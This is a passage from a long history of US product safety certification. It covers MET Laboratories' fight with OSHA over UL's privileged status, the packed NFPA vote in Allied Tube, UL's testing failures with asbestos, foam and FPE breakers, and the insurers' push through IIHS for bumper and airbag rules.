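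These rules bound employers, so a manufacturer could legally make an unlisted extinguisher but would lose every customer whose workplace needed a listed one. OSHA estimated that its requirements affected only about a tenth by value of the products that laboratories tested for safety, or $2 billion to $3 billion out of $20 billion to $30 billion. Many of the affected products had to satisfy local building codes and liability insurers anyway.

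The naming mattered a great deal to other laboratories. Manufacturers were spending between $70 million and $100 million a year on the tests that OSHA required. UL received $50 million, at least half the total, and Factory Mutual received $5 million. Independent rivals received between $5 million and $10 million, and the rest went to manufacturers' own laboratories. OSHA also found that customers put little pressure on prices. A test cost so little compared with the product that even a large fee increase would probably not have driven a manufacturer away.

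### MET Laboratories against OSHA

Leonard Frier started work as an electrician's helper at 16, without finishing high school, and taught himself enough to qualify as a professional engineer. In 1959 he founded Maryland Electrical Testing, later MET Laboratories, in Baltimore, with himself as its only employee. He decided to compete with UL in certification in 1970, just before the new federal rules began to favour UL. *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), an article in the trade magazine Compliance Engineering, gives the fullest account of what followed. It takes Frier's side, but government documents confirm the main events.

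In 1973 OSHA published a procedure for recognizing other laboratories. It drew more than 130 comments, many of them critical, and in 1974 the agency proposed to revoke it. MET had applied for recognition a month before that proposal. OSHA never put the procedure into effect or formally withdrew it, so it had no working process for handling MET's application. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, complained in 1976 and again a year later. OSHA's head replied to the second complaint that a fair solution was possible within "a matter of months".

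Five years later MET sued. The two sides settled in April 1983, when OSHA promised to develop a rule that would remove the two names and create a workable way to recognise other laboratories. Accounts that date a court order to 1983 confuse it with this settlement. In a January 1984 analysis, OSHA conceded that its rules had "effectively established an OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly", and perhaps a monopoly, because only one of the two laboratories tested some kinds of equipment. It also admitted that it had not acted earlier partly because of the cost of running a recognition scheme.

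OSHA proposed a new scheme in March 1984, held hearings that autumn and closed the record in December, but then stopped work on the rule. MET went back to court in 1987. When the government's lawyer argued that protecting workers mattered more than a competitive interest, Judge Joseph Young asked why MET should be left "twisting in the wind". That December he ordered OSHA to finish the rule within 120 days.

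The rule came out on 12 April 1988 and deleted the names from all 23 provisions, nearly twice as many as OSHA had identified in its proposal. UL's representative had told the hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named", and Factory Mutual's had agreed that other laboratories could do the work. Only one group, an association of specialist contractors, opposed the change. It feared that the public would be confused if familiar labels lost their special status.

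In place of the names, OSHA set four conditions for any laboratory that wanted recognition:

- It had to have the equipment, staff and procedures to test the products in question.
- It had to control its labels and inspect production in the factory, and check products in the field.
- It had to be completely independent of the makers and sellers of those products, and of the employers who had to use them.
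- It had to produce unbiased reports and handle complaints fairly.

The agency had considered letting laboratories declare that they met these conditions, but decided against it after commenters warned that incompetent laboratories would take advantage. The independence condition did not mention insurers, so Factory Mutual could be recognized even though insurers owned it.

UL's standards remained in use even after its name was removed. UL had written most of the test standards in use for workplace equipment, and the American National Standards Institute, which accredits private standards, had endorsed them. OSHA left references to UL's standards in its rules and accepted the endorsed ones as suitable for any laboratory to use. A rival could now test a switch against standards that UL had spent decades developing, which made it much cheaper to enter the business and gave manufacturers a reason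 to trust the newcomer's results.

### Five more years of special treatment

OSHA gave UL and Factory Mutual automatic recognition for five years so that employers would not be left unable to buy approved equipment. In 1989, MET became the first laboratory to earn recognition under the new procedure, and its certification staff grew from one to 25 by 1992. But OSHA had approved MET to test against only a few dozen named standards at a single site. Adding a standard or site could take months or years, whereas UL could adopt standards and open laboratories freely.

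UL had also begun to rely on manufacturers' own tests. When the five years ran out in June 1993, UL kept its temporary status while OSHA considered its application for renewal. MET sued for a third time in January 1994. UL joined the case and argued that OSHA had no authority to correct unfairness between competitors, because the law that created the agency was about safety at work. Underwriters Laboratories writes that it had quietly helped OSHA set up the recognition programme, which admitted rivals, but UL evidently still fought to keep its advantage over them.

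A document disclosed in the lawsuit showed that OSHA's lead auditor had told the agency that some of UL's programmes appeared to go beyond what OSHA's rules allowed. In February 1995 Young ordered OSHA to complete its review of UL and Factory Mutual promptly. A month later the agency issued an interpretation that let a laboratory accept a manufacturer's test data if the laboratory kept the final say. Compliance Engineering describes this as changing the rules to fit UL, but notes that nobody had shown UL's programmes to be dangerous.

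OSHA's *Underwriters Laboratories Incorporated* (1995), the notice renewing UL's recognition, describes those programmes in detail. In the most widely used, UL first inspected a manufacturer's laboratory and compared its results with UL's own. The manufacturer then submitted test data, and UL ran verification tests at unpredictable intervals. Another programme let experienced companies make minor changes to a listed product, such as fitting a different supplier's switch, and keep using the mark while they sent UL the paperwork. If the change did not comply, they had to remove the marks. UL also made at least four unannounced visits a year to each factory.

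These are real safeguards, but Merrill's engineers tested the samples themselves, whereas by 1995 UL was often auditing someone else's tests. That shift began before rivals had won much business, so competition cannot be its only cause. Still, manufacturers wanted faster, more convenient listings, and they could soon go to a competitor if UL refused.

OSHA had predicted that competition would reduce fees and waiting times without any loss of safety, though it admitted that it had no figures to show a net benefit. Compliance Engineering reported in 1995 that costs had come down and tests were quicker. But a manufacturer whose product fails at one laboratory can try another, which gives every laboratory a reason to be lenient. The common standards and OSHA's audits limit that risk, and a laboratory known for lax work would soon be of no use to its customers. It is hard to say how well these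 checks have worked, because nobody seems to have compared accident rates for products certified by different laboratories.

UL remained dominant after it lost its legal privilege. Inspectors and shoppers already knew its mark, and a court could not order them to trust another one. By 1995 more than ten laboratories had recognition, but UL still had at least 80% of the market for listing finished electrical products and well over 90% of the market for components. The number of products carrying its mark also kept growing, reaching 14 billion in 1997, seven times the number twenty years earlier.

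### Packing the vote on a private code

After MET's complaint about who could test a product, another case from the same period concerned who could decide whether the code allowed a product. Conduit is the tubing that protects electrical wires inside a building, and in the 1970s most of it was steel. The company Indian Head made conduit from polyvinyl chloride, a plastic. It proposed that the 1981 edition of the National Electrical Code permit its product, and one of the NFPA's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting, where any member present could vote.

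Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with other steel companies to plan how to defeat the proposal. They recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and attend the meeting, and spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel. Allied alone brought 155, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Organisers told the recruits where to sit and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke about the technical merits. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

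The NFPA's directors rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. Indian Head sued under the antitrust laws, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law tripled. Allied argued that it was immune because American law protects companies that band together to lobby a government, and governments routinely turned this code into law. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, decided on 13 June 1988, the day OSHA's new rule took effect. The Court reasoned that the NFPA was not a legislature, since many of its members had a financial interest in keeping competitors out and no voter had elected them.

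The Court based its reasoning on the power that the code had before any government adopted it. Laboratories such as UL normally refused to list a product that did not meet the code. Many insurers would not cover a building that departed from it, and many inspectors, contractors and distributors would not use products outside it. The jury had awarded damages only for sales that Indian Head lost in this way, not for any lost because a city had made the code law. The ways in which UL's mark had gained force thus reinforced each other, and anyone who captured one vote in a private association could use all of these ways to exclude a rival.

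The steel companies had a safety argument, since burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes. The Court did not object to their making that argument to the panel and the meeting, but paying to fill the meeting with people who had not come to consider arguments exposed them to liability.

Code-writing bodies can be liable, as well as the companies that manipulate them. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable after committee volunteers with ties to one maker of boiler parts used its authority to suggest that a competitor's device was unsafe. David Swankin, a specialist in consumer affairs, cited the decision at OSHA's 1984 hearings when he urged the agency to require laboratories to have fair complaint procedures. OSHA adopted his suggestion.

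### Who controlled UL after the insurers

UL's governance changed more slowly than its funding. When UL became a non-profit corporation in 1936, insurers' officers still held 13 of its 15 trustee seats. Thirty years later, Congress was debating new product safety laws, and UL's leaders worried that federal agencies might take over some of its work. In 1967 its president, Baron Whitaker, told a congressional hearing that any national commission on product safety should include safety officials, technical experts and electrical manufacturers.

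At the 1968 annual meeting, Whitaker announced that UL would admit members from consumer groups, government, public utilities and other fields, alongside the insurance industry. No single interest could hold more than a third of the trustees' seats. On a board of 15, this would have cut the insurers from 13 seats to at most five. If control is measured by board seats, insurers controlled UL for about half a century after they stopped funding it.

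New members in 1969 included the director of the National Bureau of Standards and the commandant of the Coast Guard. UL also created a consumer council and increased factory inspections from one a year to four. Its contracts began requiring manufacturers to reimburse UL for losses if a marked product did not meet its standard. The cap on trustees addressed the fear that one group might outvote the rest, but UL's income still came from manufacturers.

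UL also kept a role in federal regulation. In 1975 the new Consumer Product Safety Commission invited proposals for a compulsory standard on television sets, which could catch fire, give shocks or implode. The commission chose UL, whose staff spent 7,000 hours of engineering time on the work and concluded that no compulsory standard was needed. They may well have been right, but UL had an interest in that conclusion because its business was voluntary standards.

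Competition then pushed UL towards becoming an ordinary company. In 2001 its trustees hired Loring Knoblauch, the first president from outside the organisation. He cut 2,400 employees and eventually hired 2,500 others, so by 2004 nearly half the staff had been there less than four years. His successor, Keith Williams, said that rivals had been more commercial and flexible, while UL had become "like a government service in some ways".

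In April 2011 UL's trustees resolved to move testing, inspection and certification into a for-profit company, which they did in 2012. The non-profit parent continued to write standards, do research and educate the public, and it owned all the company's shares. Williams acknowledged that people would be suspicious, because directors and officers had often made a lot of money from such conversions elsewhere. UL answered that the parent's ownership would prevent this, while the company gained easier access to capital.

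The parent split again in 2022, into three organizations. UL Research Institutes, a non-profit, does safety research. UL Standards & Engagement, also a non-profit, writes the standards. UL Solutions, a company, tests and certifies products. UL Solutions went public on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024 at $28 a share. UL Standards & Engagement sold 33.8 million of the shares for about $946 million and kept control through a class of shares with ten votes each.

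UL Standards & Engagement, which writes UL's standards, therefore owns most of UL Solutions, which earns money by testing products against them. A new standard can create business for UL Solutions, and part of the profit goes back to UL Standards & Engagement. Rival laboratories can test against the same standards, which limits what UL Standards & Engagement could gain by slanting a requirement towards its own company. But the rivals would have no reason to object to a standard that created unnecessary testing, since they would be paid for it too.

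## Hazards that UL testing missed

In his first test report for UL, Merrill evaluated an asbestos paper only on how it handled fire and moisture. Builders went on to use asbestos throughout the United States because it resisted fire, and its dust later killed many people who worked with it.

### Asbestos and the fire codes

The NBFU, which controlled UL, and the NFPA both recommended asbestos for fire protection. In *Engineering Standards as Collaborative Projects*, the historian Maines traces how one such recommendation became law. In 1943 the insurance industry, fire protection organisations and the federal government drew up a standard for insulating boilers and other heating equipment near anything that could burn. Eight of the nine kinds of insulation it approved contained asbestos. Builders could use the ninth on boilers and furnaces but not on hot pipes, so following the standard meant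 insulating hot pipes with asbestos. Hundreds of building codes incorporated the standard between 1943 and 1991.

The danger was already known by then. Factory inspectors had noticed as early as 1898 that breathing the fibres harmed workers, according to the history site Bunk, and one of them called it "the evil dust". In 1938 the US Public Health Service published a study of asbestos textile workers and recommended a limit on airborne dust. Its researchers thought no new cases would appear below that limit, so standard-setters in 1943 may have believed the problem was under control. But the study covered textile mills, and the 1943 standard put asbestos into ordinary basements, where later repairs could release the dust. The standard stayed in building codes until 1991, 53 years after the Public Health Service's warning.

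UL doesn't bear sole blame for the 1943 standard, which was a joint product, and asbestos did stop fires. Newer classes of American warship had asbestos curtains and fire doors, and Bunk reports that no ships were lost to fire after 1942. Yet as many as a third of all asbestos-related cancers in the country were later linked to Navy ships or shipyards. In *Asbestos and Fire*, Maines treats asbestos as a material that people developed to save lives and gave up when its risks seemed to outweigh its benefits.

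That weighing came late partly because fire insurers paid for the tests. A fire insurer lost money when a building burned, but owed nothing under a fire policy when an insulation worker fell ill decades later, so the illness would never have appeared in its claims records. Better fire testing would not have revealed the hazard, which factory inspectors and medical researchers found instead.

### How the tunnel test works

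UL also used asbestos to define a perfect score in one of its most influential tests. Albert Steiner of UL developed the test to measure how fast flame travels over a building material, after several deadly fires spread quickly along walls and ceilings. UL published it as a standard in 1950, and all four model building codes later adopted it.

The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, described the apparatus in 1977 as a brick-lined tunnel about 25 feet long, 18 inches wide and a foot high, with the sample forming its ceiling. Gas burners at one end hold a flame 4.5 feet long against the sample while a fan draws air through. An observer at a row of windows records how far the flame advances over ten minutes.

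Asbestos-cement board, which does not burn, scores 0. Red oak flooring, which carries the flame to the far end in five and a half minutes, scores 100. Codes generally treated a score of 25 or less as very safe.

UL adjusted the tunnel to keep the oak result steady. When new windows smoothed the airflow and slowed the flame, UL put five bricks on the tunnel floor to stir the air, so that the flame again took five and a half minutes to spread along the oak. This kept the test consistent for wood but did not ensure that other materials would behave in the tunnel as they would in a room. Results also varied between tunnels. When eleven laboratories tested the same materials, the standard deviation of their flame scores was as much as 43% of the average.

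### Why foam scored well and burned fast

Building codes have applied the tunnel test to foam plastic insulation since 1961, according to *Healthier Insulation*, a page by the Green Science Policy Institute, which campaigns against flame retardants. Researchers at the University of California and at Factory Mutual, the insurer-owned laboratory, then showed that some foams that scored well on the test burned very quickly when they lined the corner of a room.

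UL investigated, and its results undermined its own test. Its engineers lined a small room with each material and lit a 20-pound stack of wood, which burns about as fiercely as a small upholstered chair. A foam that scored 22 filled the room with fire in 80 seconds, while a wood product that scored 178 took four minutes and 20 seconds, even though a lower score was supposed to mean a safer material.

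The scoring formula was part of the problem. Until 1976, if the flame stopped well short of the end of the tunnel, the score depended only on how far it had gone, at about five points for each foot beyond the burner's own flame. A flame that covered four feet in a few seconds got the same score as one that took ten minutes. The score also jumped sharply at the end of the tunnel. If a flame took 33 seconds to travel almost to the end and stopped there, the material scored 77.5, but if the flame passed the end in the same time, the score was 1,000.

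The formula doesn't explain why the flame in the tunnel stopped at all. William Parker of the National Bureau of Standards, who had put instruments in UL's tunnel during a 1974 staff exchange, later offered an explanation in *An Assessment of Correlations Between Laboratory and Full Scale Experiments* (1983). He found that the oxygen level near the tunnel floor hardly fell, contrary to the common view that the flame ran short of oxygen. The foam hadn't burned away either, since plenty was left after five minutes.

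Parker's hypothesis depends on how much new flame each patch of burning material produces. If a square metre of burning surface gives off *q* kilowatts of heat, and each kilowatt produces *f* square metres of flame, then that square metre adds *f* × *q* square metres of flame. In Parker's measurements, *f* was 0.022, and one fire-retardant foam gave off about 23 kilowatts per square metre, so *fq* was about a half.

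The burner flame covers the first 4.5 feet of the foam. That foam burns and extends the flame by half that length, or 2.25 feet, which ignites more foam and adds another 1.1 feet, and so on, with each addition half the previous one. The total length approaches 4.5 / (1 − *fq*), or 9 feet, so the flame stops 4.5 feet beyond the burner's flame. The measured spread beyond the burner's flame was 5.5 feet.

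In a burning room the walls and ceiling heat one another, so the foam gives off more heat. If *q* rises above about 45, *fq* exceeds one, so each step is larger than the last and the fire spreads until it runs out of foam. It spreads quickly because foam is so light that its surface reaches burning temperature almost at once. Parker admitted that his figures for *q* were rough, but a small Canadian experiment supports the idea. When researchers laid aluminium foil on the tunnel floor to reflect heat back at a foam, the flame travelled eight feet instead of six.

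Parker compared tunnel scores with four series of room fires and found a good match only for conventional materials such as wood and plasterboard. Steiner had designed the test with such materials in mind, which is most of UL's defence. But the defence is incomplete, because UL's own room tests included plywood treated with fire retardant, which had scored 25 in the tunnel and still produced temperatures typical of a room fully on fire.

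### The FTC case and its aftermath

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted on the marketing of foam before building codes had dealt with its use. In August 1973 a trade magazine reported the agency's view under the headline *FTC Says Plastics Are a Serious Fire Hazard*. The next year the FTC ruled that manufacturers had described foam plastics misleadingly. Twenty-five companies agreed to stop calling their foams "self-extinguishing" or "slow burning" unless that was true in actual fires (Slater, 1978, *Development of A Data Base for Assessing Plastics Fire Hazards*). The consent orders also called for a hazard alert to users of the products (Building Official and Code Administrator, 1974, *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC*). By then, codes had relied on the tunnel test for foam for about thirteen years.

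The case changed advertising more than testing. One consent order required a disclaimer with flame-spread ratings, but when a commenter asked UMTA, the federal transit agency, to include the disclaimer in its fire safety advice, the agency replied that the disclaimer did not affect its use of the test. A new scoring method in 1976 removed the jump in the formula by measuring the area under a graph of distance against time. But it gave the same score, 50, to a flame that crept to the end of the tunnel over ten minutes and to one that covered half the distance in seconds and stopped. For foam, Canada adopted a formula that divided distance by time. Parker considered it a decided improvement, but a flame that shot forward and then crept the last few inches got too low a score because of its slow finish.

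American codes kept the tunnel test, and in 2013 the trade journal *Interface* was still quoting a provision that applied it to foam. Manufacturers add flame retardants so that their foam will pass, and some of those chemicals are a suspected health hazard, a milder version of the problem with asbestos. The Green Science Policy Institute argues that the retardants add no safety where codes already require plasterboard over the foam, or where the foam lies under concrete or soil. California accepted part of that argument and allowed untreated foam below ground from January 2020. The evidence was less one-sided than campaigners suggest, because the report behind California's decision found that retardants did affect how quickly fires started and spread (Melton, *Do Flame Retardants Work?*).

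### Federal Pacific Electric

UL's test for circuit breakers closely matches what a breaker has to do in a house. The breaker must carry its rated current and cut the power within a set time if the current goes too high. Federal Pacific Electric (FPE) made Stab-Lok breakers that went into millions of American homes with UL's mark on them, but many of the breakers did not meet UL's requirements.

Reliance Electric, a subsidiary of Exxon, bought FPE in 1979 and in June 1980 told the Consumer Product Safety Commission that many of its circuit breakers did not fully comply. In a 1982 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted in Legal Reader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018), Reliance said that FPE had obtained UL's approval "through the use of deceptive and improper practices".

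Reliance had legal reasons to admit fraud before the sale but deny that the breakers were dangerous. *Federal Pacific Electric Stab-Lok Historic Dates*, a timeline on an electricians' forum, records that in September 1980 Reliance sued the company that had taken on the liabilities of FPE's former owner. Fraud before the sale would help that suit, while admitting that the breakers were dangerous could have exposed Reliance to claims from householders. The timeline also records an offer in 1981 to replace or modify certain breakers, mostly commercial and industrial, and none in homes.

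The commission's own tests confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's requirements. Reliance replied that the breakers would trip reliably at most levels of overload unless they had been repeatedly abused, and that at the few levels where they might not trip, the current was too low to heat household wiring dangerously. When it closed the case, the CPSC (1983) said its staff had too little data to accept or refute these claims. Collecting the data would have cost several million dollars of its $34 million budget for the year, and the commission had known hazards to address elsewhere.

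The commission never cleared the breakers, although many people read the release that way. According to a CPSC meeting log, Jesse Aronstein, a consulting engineer, complained that the release's wording was ambiguous. A note added to the release in 2011 explains that the commission reached no decision about the breakers' safety. Aronstein considers the breakers dangerous and thinks owners should replace them. His report, published in InspectAPedia's *Hazardous FPE Stab Lok Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2024), cites a New Jersey court's finding that FPE committed fraud in both testing and labelling them. The finding establishes how FPE got the UL mark, but it doesn't supply the data the commission lacked on how often the breakers cause fires. Even without that data, the failed tests are reason enough not to rely on the breakers.

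UL can reasonably say that it was deceived, but its factory inspections were meant to catch such goods, and in 1969 it had increased them from one a year to four. This was a big improvement for honest factories. If visits are evenly spaced, a fault that begins on a random day lasts about six weeks on average before an inspector arrives, instead of six months. But a maker that is willing to cheat can prepare for four visits as well as for one. Buying breakers from shops and testing them without telling the maker would have been a better check, because FPE could not have chosen which ones UL saw.

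### Whether a certifier pays for a bad test

American courts have allowed people injured by a certified product to sue the certifier for negligence. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware refused to throw out a claim against UL by a man hurt when a fire extinguisher exploded. Two years later, a California appeals court let a shopper who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval the shoes carried. Under both rulings, the injured person still has to prove that the certifier was careless and that the carelessness led to the injury.

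This rule gives a laboratory some reason to test properly even when its customer would prefer a quick pass, but it would have done little about these failures. Merrill did not test the asbestos paper carelessly. A laboratory that gave foam a score of 22 had usually followed the standard exactly, so a claimant would have had to challenge the standard itself. In a case about the circuit breakers, UL could have replied that FPE had lied to it, and the claimant would have had to show that a careful laboratory would have noticed.

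UL's contracts also made manufacturers reimburse UL for losses from substandard products. This put the cost on the company best able to prevent the defect, but it created a moral hazard for UL, which had less to lose from a poor inspection as long as the manufacturer could pay.

Lawsuits against manufacturers probably influenced certification more than lawsuits against certifiers did. Around 1980 the National Bureau of Standards counted at least 100 organisations that certified products in the United States, and expected the rise in product liability suits to bring them more business. A manufacturer facing such a suit can point to a certification mark as evidence that it took care. A mark from a lenient laboratory is nearly as useful for this as one from a strict laboratory, unless the court looks closely at the laboratory's work.

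## How auto insurers moved from sponsoring research to pressing for federal rules, 1959 to 1992

Three insurance associations, representing more than 500 companies and about 80% of the US auto insurance market, founded IIHS in 1959 to "conduct, sponsor, and encourage" safety programmes, a phrase IIHS quoted on its fiftieth anniversary. For its first ten years, IIHS mainly funded research by universities and other organisations.

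Most people who worked on road safety in the 1950s blamed crashes on drivers, but one insurer, Liberty Mutual, tried to change the car. Between 1951 and 1961 it paid for two prototypes, Survival Cars I and II, in which people could survive a crash at 40 to 50 mph. Carmakers ignored or mocked the prototypes, and insurers then left car design alone for a decade, as Albaum recounts in *Safety Sells* (2005), a history of the airbag. Albaum was an insurance executive who sat on IIHS's board for 18 years, and he says he is not neutral. But he also interviewed the insurers' opponents, and some of what he reports embarrasses the insurers.

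Annual road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966, when Congress created a federal agency to set safety standards for new cars. Insurance premiums were also rising. By about 1970, according to Albaum, insurers had begun to see federal rules as one way to slow the rise in premiums, and had become less reluctant to challenge the car industry.

IIHS's governors voted in 1968 to turn it into a research organisation, according to The News Wheel's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety*. Insurers continued to fund it. IIHS's *Member groups* describes the institute as "wholly supported" by insurers and their associations, so, unlike UL, it doesn't risk losing manufacturers' fees when it criticises a product. More than 100 companies now belong, and they write 94% of US private auto liability premiums. Members get access to industry-wide loss data in return for their funding.

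### William Haddon and the second collision

The governors' choice of William Haddon as president mattered as much as the vote. Haddon, a public health doctor, had studied car injuries at the New York State Health Department much as an epidemiologist studies a disease. In 1966 President Johnson picked him to run the new federal agency later renamed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). President Nixon's transportation secretary, John Volpe, asked for his resignation in February 1969, and Haddon moved to IIHS almost at once.

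Haddon thought the word "accident" made injuries harder to understand because it suggested that they were random. An injury happens when the body receives more energy than it can withstand, and engineers can study how that energy reaches the body. Haddon and his colleague James Goddard distinguished the crash from the "second collision", in which the occupant hits the inside of the car.

When a tired driver leaves a wet bend at night and hits a pole at 30 mph, Haddon's approach is to look for ways to reduce the harm at each stage, in addition to considering the driver's mistake. IRMI's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety* describes IIHS's research in the same terms.

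| Stage | Driver | Car | Road and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before impact | Rests before the trip | Good tyres and headlights | A surface that grips in the wet |
| During impact | Wears a seat belt | A front end that crumples and a cabin that doesn't | A pole that breaks away |
| After impact | Carries medical details | A fuel tank that doesn't leak | An ambulance within reach |

The middle row is largely about stopping distance. Someone who slows steadily from speed *v* to a stop over a distance *d* decelerates at *v*² / 2*d*. An unbelted driver keeps moving at 30 mph while the front of the car crumples, then stops against the steering wheel in perhaps 5 centimetres, decelerating at about 180 times the acceleration of gravity. If a belt or airbag slows the driver with the car, over 60 centimetres, the deceleration is about 15 times that of gravity.

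Haddon preferred what he called passive measures, which work without any effort from the person they protect. His examples were pasteurised milk and chlorinated water. Checks in the late 1960s found that only about a fifth of motorists wore their lap belts. At that rate, even if belts prevented half of the deaths among people who wore them, they would prevent only a tenth of deaths among all motorists. An automatic device could save more lives even if it protected each person less well.

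In 1973 Haddon presented the tests in the last row of the table to Congress. IIHS had driven six new cars into the backs of six parked ones at 36 to 40 mph. The fuel tank failed in every parked car, and two caught fire. In a Ford Pinto, part of the rear axle assembly tore the tank, which leaked more than a quart of petrol a minute, according to IIHS's *Status Report* (1973). Haddon complained that the government had announced a fuel tank standard in 1967, proposed a crash test in January 1969 and then put off acting until at least 1976. He had been the government's safety chief during both announcements, so he was asking his old agency to finish a job it had begun under him. IIHS credits its tests with leading to the federal rules that followed. The tests probably added pressure, but the government had been planning a standard since 1967.

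### The bumper tests

IIHS began low-speed bumper tests in 1969 by running cars into a flat barrier at 5 mph. Crashes at that speed seldom hurt anyone, but they could be expensive. In tests of the early 1970s, a 5 mph front crash caused an average of $332 in damage to large sedans and $150 to small cars. A typical collision premium in California was about $60 a year, so repairing one large sedan would have used up more than five years of premiums, or nearly four after the usual $100 deductible.

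The 1966 safety law did little about repair costs because it covered only deaths and injuries. Its first draft had also mentioned property damage, but carmakers apparently got that removed. The first federal bumper standard, which applied to 1973 models, therefore had to focus on protecting safety equipment such as lights and fuel lines. Congress addressed repair costs in 1972 with the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act, which required the government to set a bumper standard to reduce them.

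Critics and supporters agree that IIHS had a large part in bringing about the federal bumper rules. Automotive Fleet's *Insurance Institute Assesses Bumper Damage in Crash Tests* credits the institute's tests with bringing about the first rules. Reason's *Billion Dollar Bumpers*, a hostile article from the mid-1970s, blames the insurance lobby for both the standard and the 1972 Act. The standard at first required cars to withstand impacts at 5 mph in front and 2.5 mph in the rear, and by the 1975 models, 5 mph at both ends.

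Several of Reason's objections rest on measurements, so they deserve an answer. IIHS had accused carmakers of building more fragile cars, but a Society of Automotive Engineers team examined the institute's own data and found no consistent trend in repair costs. The Automobile Club of Southern California studied more than 50,000 claims and found that those above $250 made up about 90% of the money paid out. A better bumper could do little about most of that damage. The club also measured 1974 cars while they braked. When both cars in a pair braked, the front of one dipped and the back of the other rose, and their bumpers failed to line up in 97% of trials.

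The claims study understates the benefit of bumpers. Owners paid for damage below the deductible themselves, so insurers received no claims for much of the minor damage that bumpers are best at preventing. The club estimated that a bumper costing an extra $50 would earn a 10% discount on that $60 premium, saving the owner $60 over ten years, or $10 more than the bumper cost. Reason thought $200 was a more realistic cost by the time of its article, and at that price the discount would take 33 years to cover the cost.

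NHTSA itself proposed a lower standard, arguing that the bumpers no longer paid for themselves, but changed its mind in March 1975 after public hearings. A later federal evaluation, which Indie Auto's *Hemmings highlights late 70s attack against U.S. bumper regulations* (2020) summarises, found that front bumpers reduced the frequency of damage by 28% to 37% and were worth their cost, even counting the extra fuel that the heavier cars burned. It also found that rear bumpers cost more than they saved.

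Those findings would have justified relaxing the rear requirement. In 1982 the Reagan administration cut the test speed to 2.5 mph at both ends and allowed unlimited damage to the bumper itself. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so the new test was a quarter as severe. IIHS kept testing bumpers and later asked the government to reconsider. In 2007 it put 17 midsize cars through four low-speed crashes each, and only three had repair bills under $1,500 in all four, as Insurance Journal's *Study* (2007) reported.

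### What insurance claims add to crash tests

A barrier test shows how one design performs in one kind of crash. IIHS set up HLDI in 1972 to collect insurers' records and publish what each make and model cost them in ordinary use. HLDI covers six kinds of insurance: collision, damage to other people's property, injury to other people, two kinds of medical coverage for the car's own occupants, and a category that includes theft.

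A car model's average loss is its claims per insured car per year multiplied by the average payment per claim. Suppose owners of one model make 8 collision claims per 100 cars a year, at $1,000 each, and owners of another make 5, at $1,400 each. The first model costs insurers $80 per car a year and the second $70, even though the second costs more to repair.

One of HLDI's first findings was that small cars had higher collision losses than large cars, even though they had the lowest repair bills in the 5 mph barrier tests. Many people had expected small cars to have lower losses, partly because they thought small cars could avoid accidents more easily. The barrier tests did not account for how often people crashed or how fast they were going.

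Claims data are limited because they reflect the driver as well as the car. If young men buy a certain model and drive it fast, its losses will be high even if it is well designed. The data also arrive late, since a model has to be on the road for some time before its claims mean much. Laboratory researchers can test a car as soon as it goes on sale and know exactly what caused the damage. Because the two bodies operated together, IIHS could check whether a design that did well in the laboratory also reduced claims.

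### The fight over automatic restraints

The airbag was the kind of device Haddon wanted. A sensor detects the crash, and gas fills a bag in the roughly 40 milliseconds before the occupant would hit the inside of the car. At a 1968 meeting with carmakers, while he still ran the federal agency, Haddon put airbags near the top of his priorities but warned against forcing them into use before anyone had fully evaluated them.

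In 1969 the agency proposed requiring automatic protection, and it issued its first rule in November 1970. Carmakers could use airbags or any other device that worked without help from the occupant, such as a belt that closed with the door. Insurers were slow to take a side. Allstate was the only auto insurer to comment on the 1970 proposal. IIHS did not comment, though it covered the issue in its newsletter and gave federal officials a platform.

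The rule was then delayed for years. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained to President Nixon in the Oval Office about the cost of safety rules. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that the president told him to have the airbag regulations stopped. That autumn the agency proposed postponing the requirement until 1975 and letting carmakers fit an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress barred the agency from requiring it. The transportation secretary suspended the requirement for automatic protection in 1976, and his successor reinstated it in 1977, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. NHTSA estimated at the time that automatic restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

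By this time insurers had become active supporters of the rule. IIHS crash-tested airbags in 1976 and showed the results to a congressional committee. A group of insurers supported an analysis by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who put the rule's net benefit at $2.5 billion.

In October 1981 NHTSA's new head, Raymond Peck, cancelled the requirement. The agency had once expected 60% of new cars to have airbags, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Owners could permanently detach most of those belts. Peck argued that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might barely increase belt use.

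### State Farm goes to court

Allstate had campaigned for airbags for nearly a decade, but its chairman did not want to lead an attack on the Reagan administration. State Farm took the lead instead, to general surprise, since it had concentrated on bumpers. Haddon had convinced State Farm's general counsel, Don McHugh, that automatic protection was better. McHugh then persuaded the chief executive by arguing that the rule would save lives and save State Farm money. State Farm and the National Association of Independent Insurers challenged the rule's cancellation in a federal appeals court and won. The carmakers and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

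The Court had to decide whether NHTSA had acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, the usual legal test for an agency's decision, not whether airbags were a good idea. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, Justice Byron White (1983) held that an agency must give reasons for cancelling a rule, just as it must for making one.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to justify its decision on airbags. They reasoned that if detachable belts were useless, the obvious answer was to stop accepting them and require airbags, an option the agency had never discussed. They did not accept carmakers' preference for belts as an excuse, because the industry had fought "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag.

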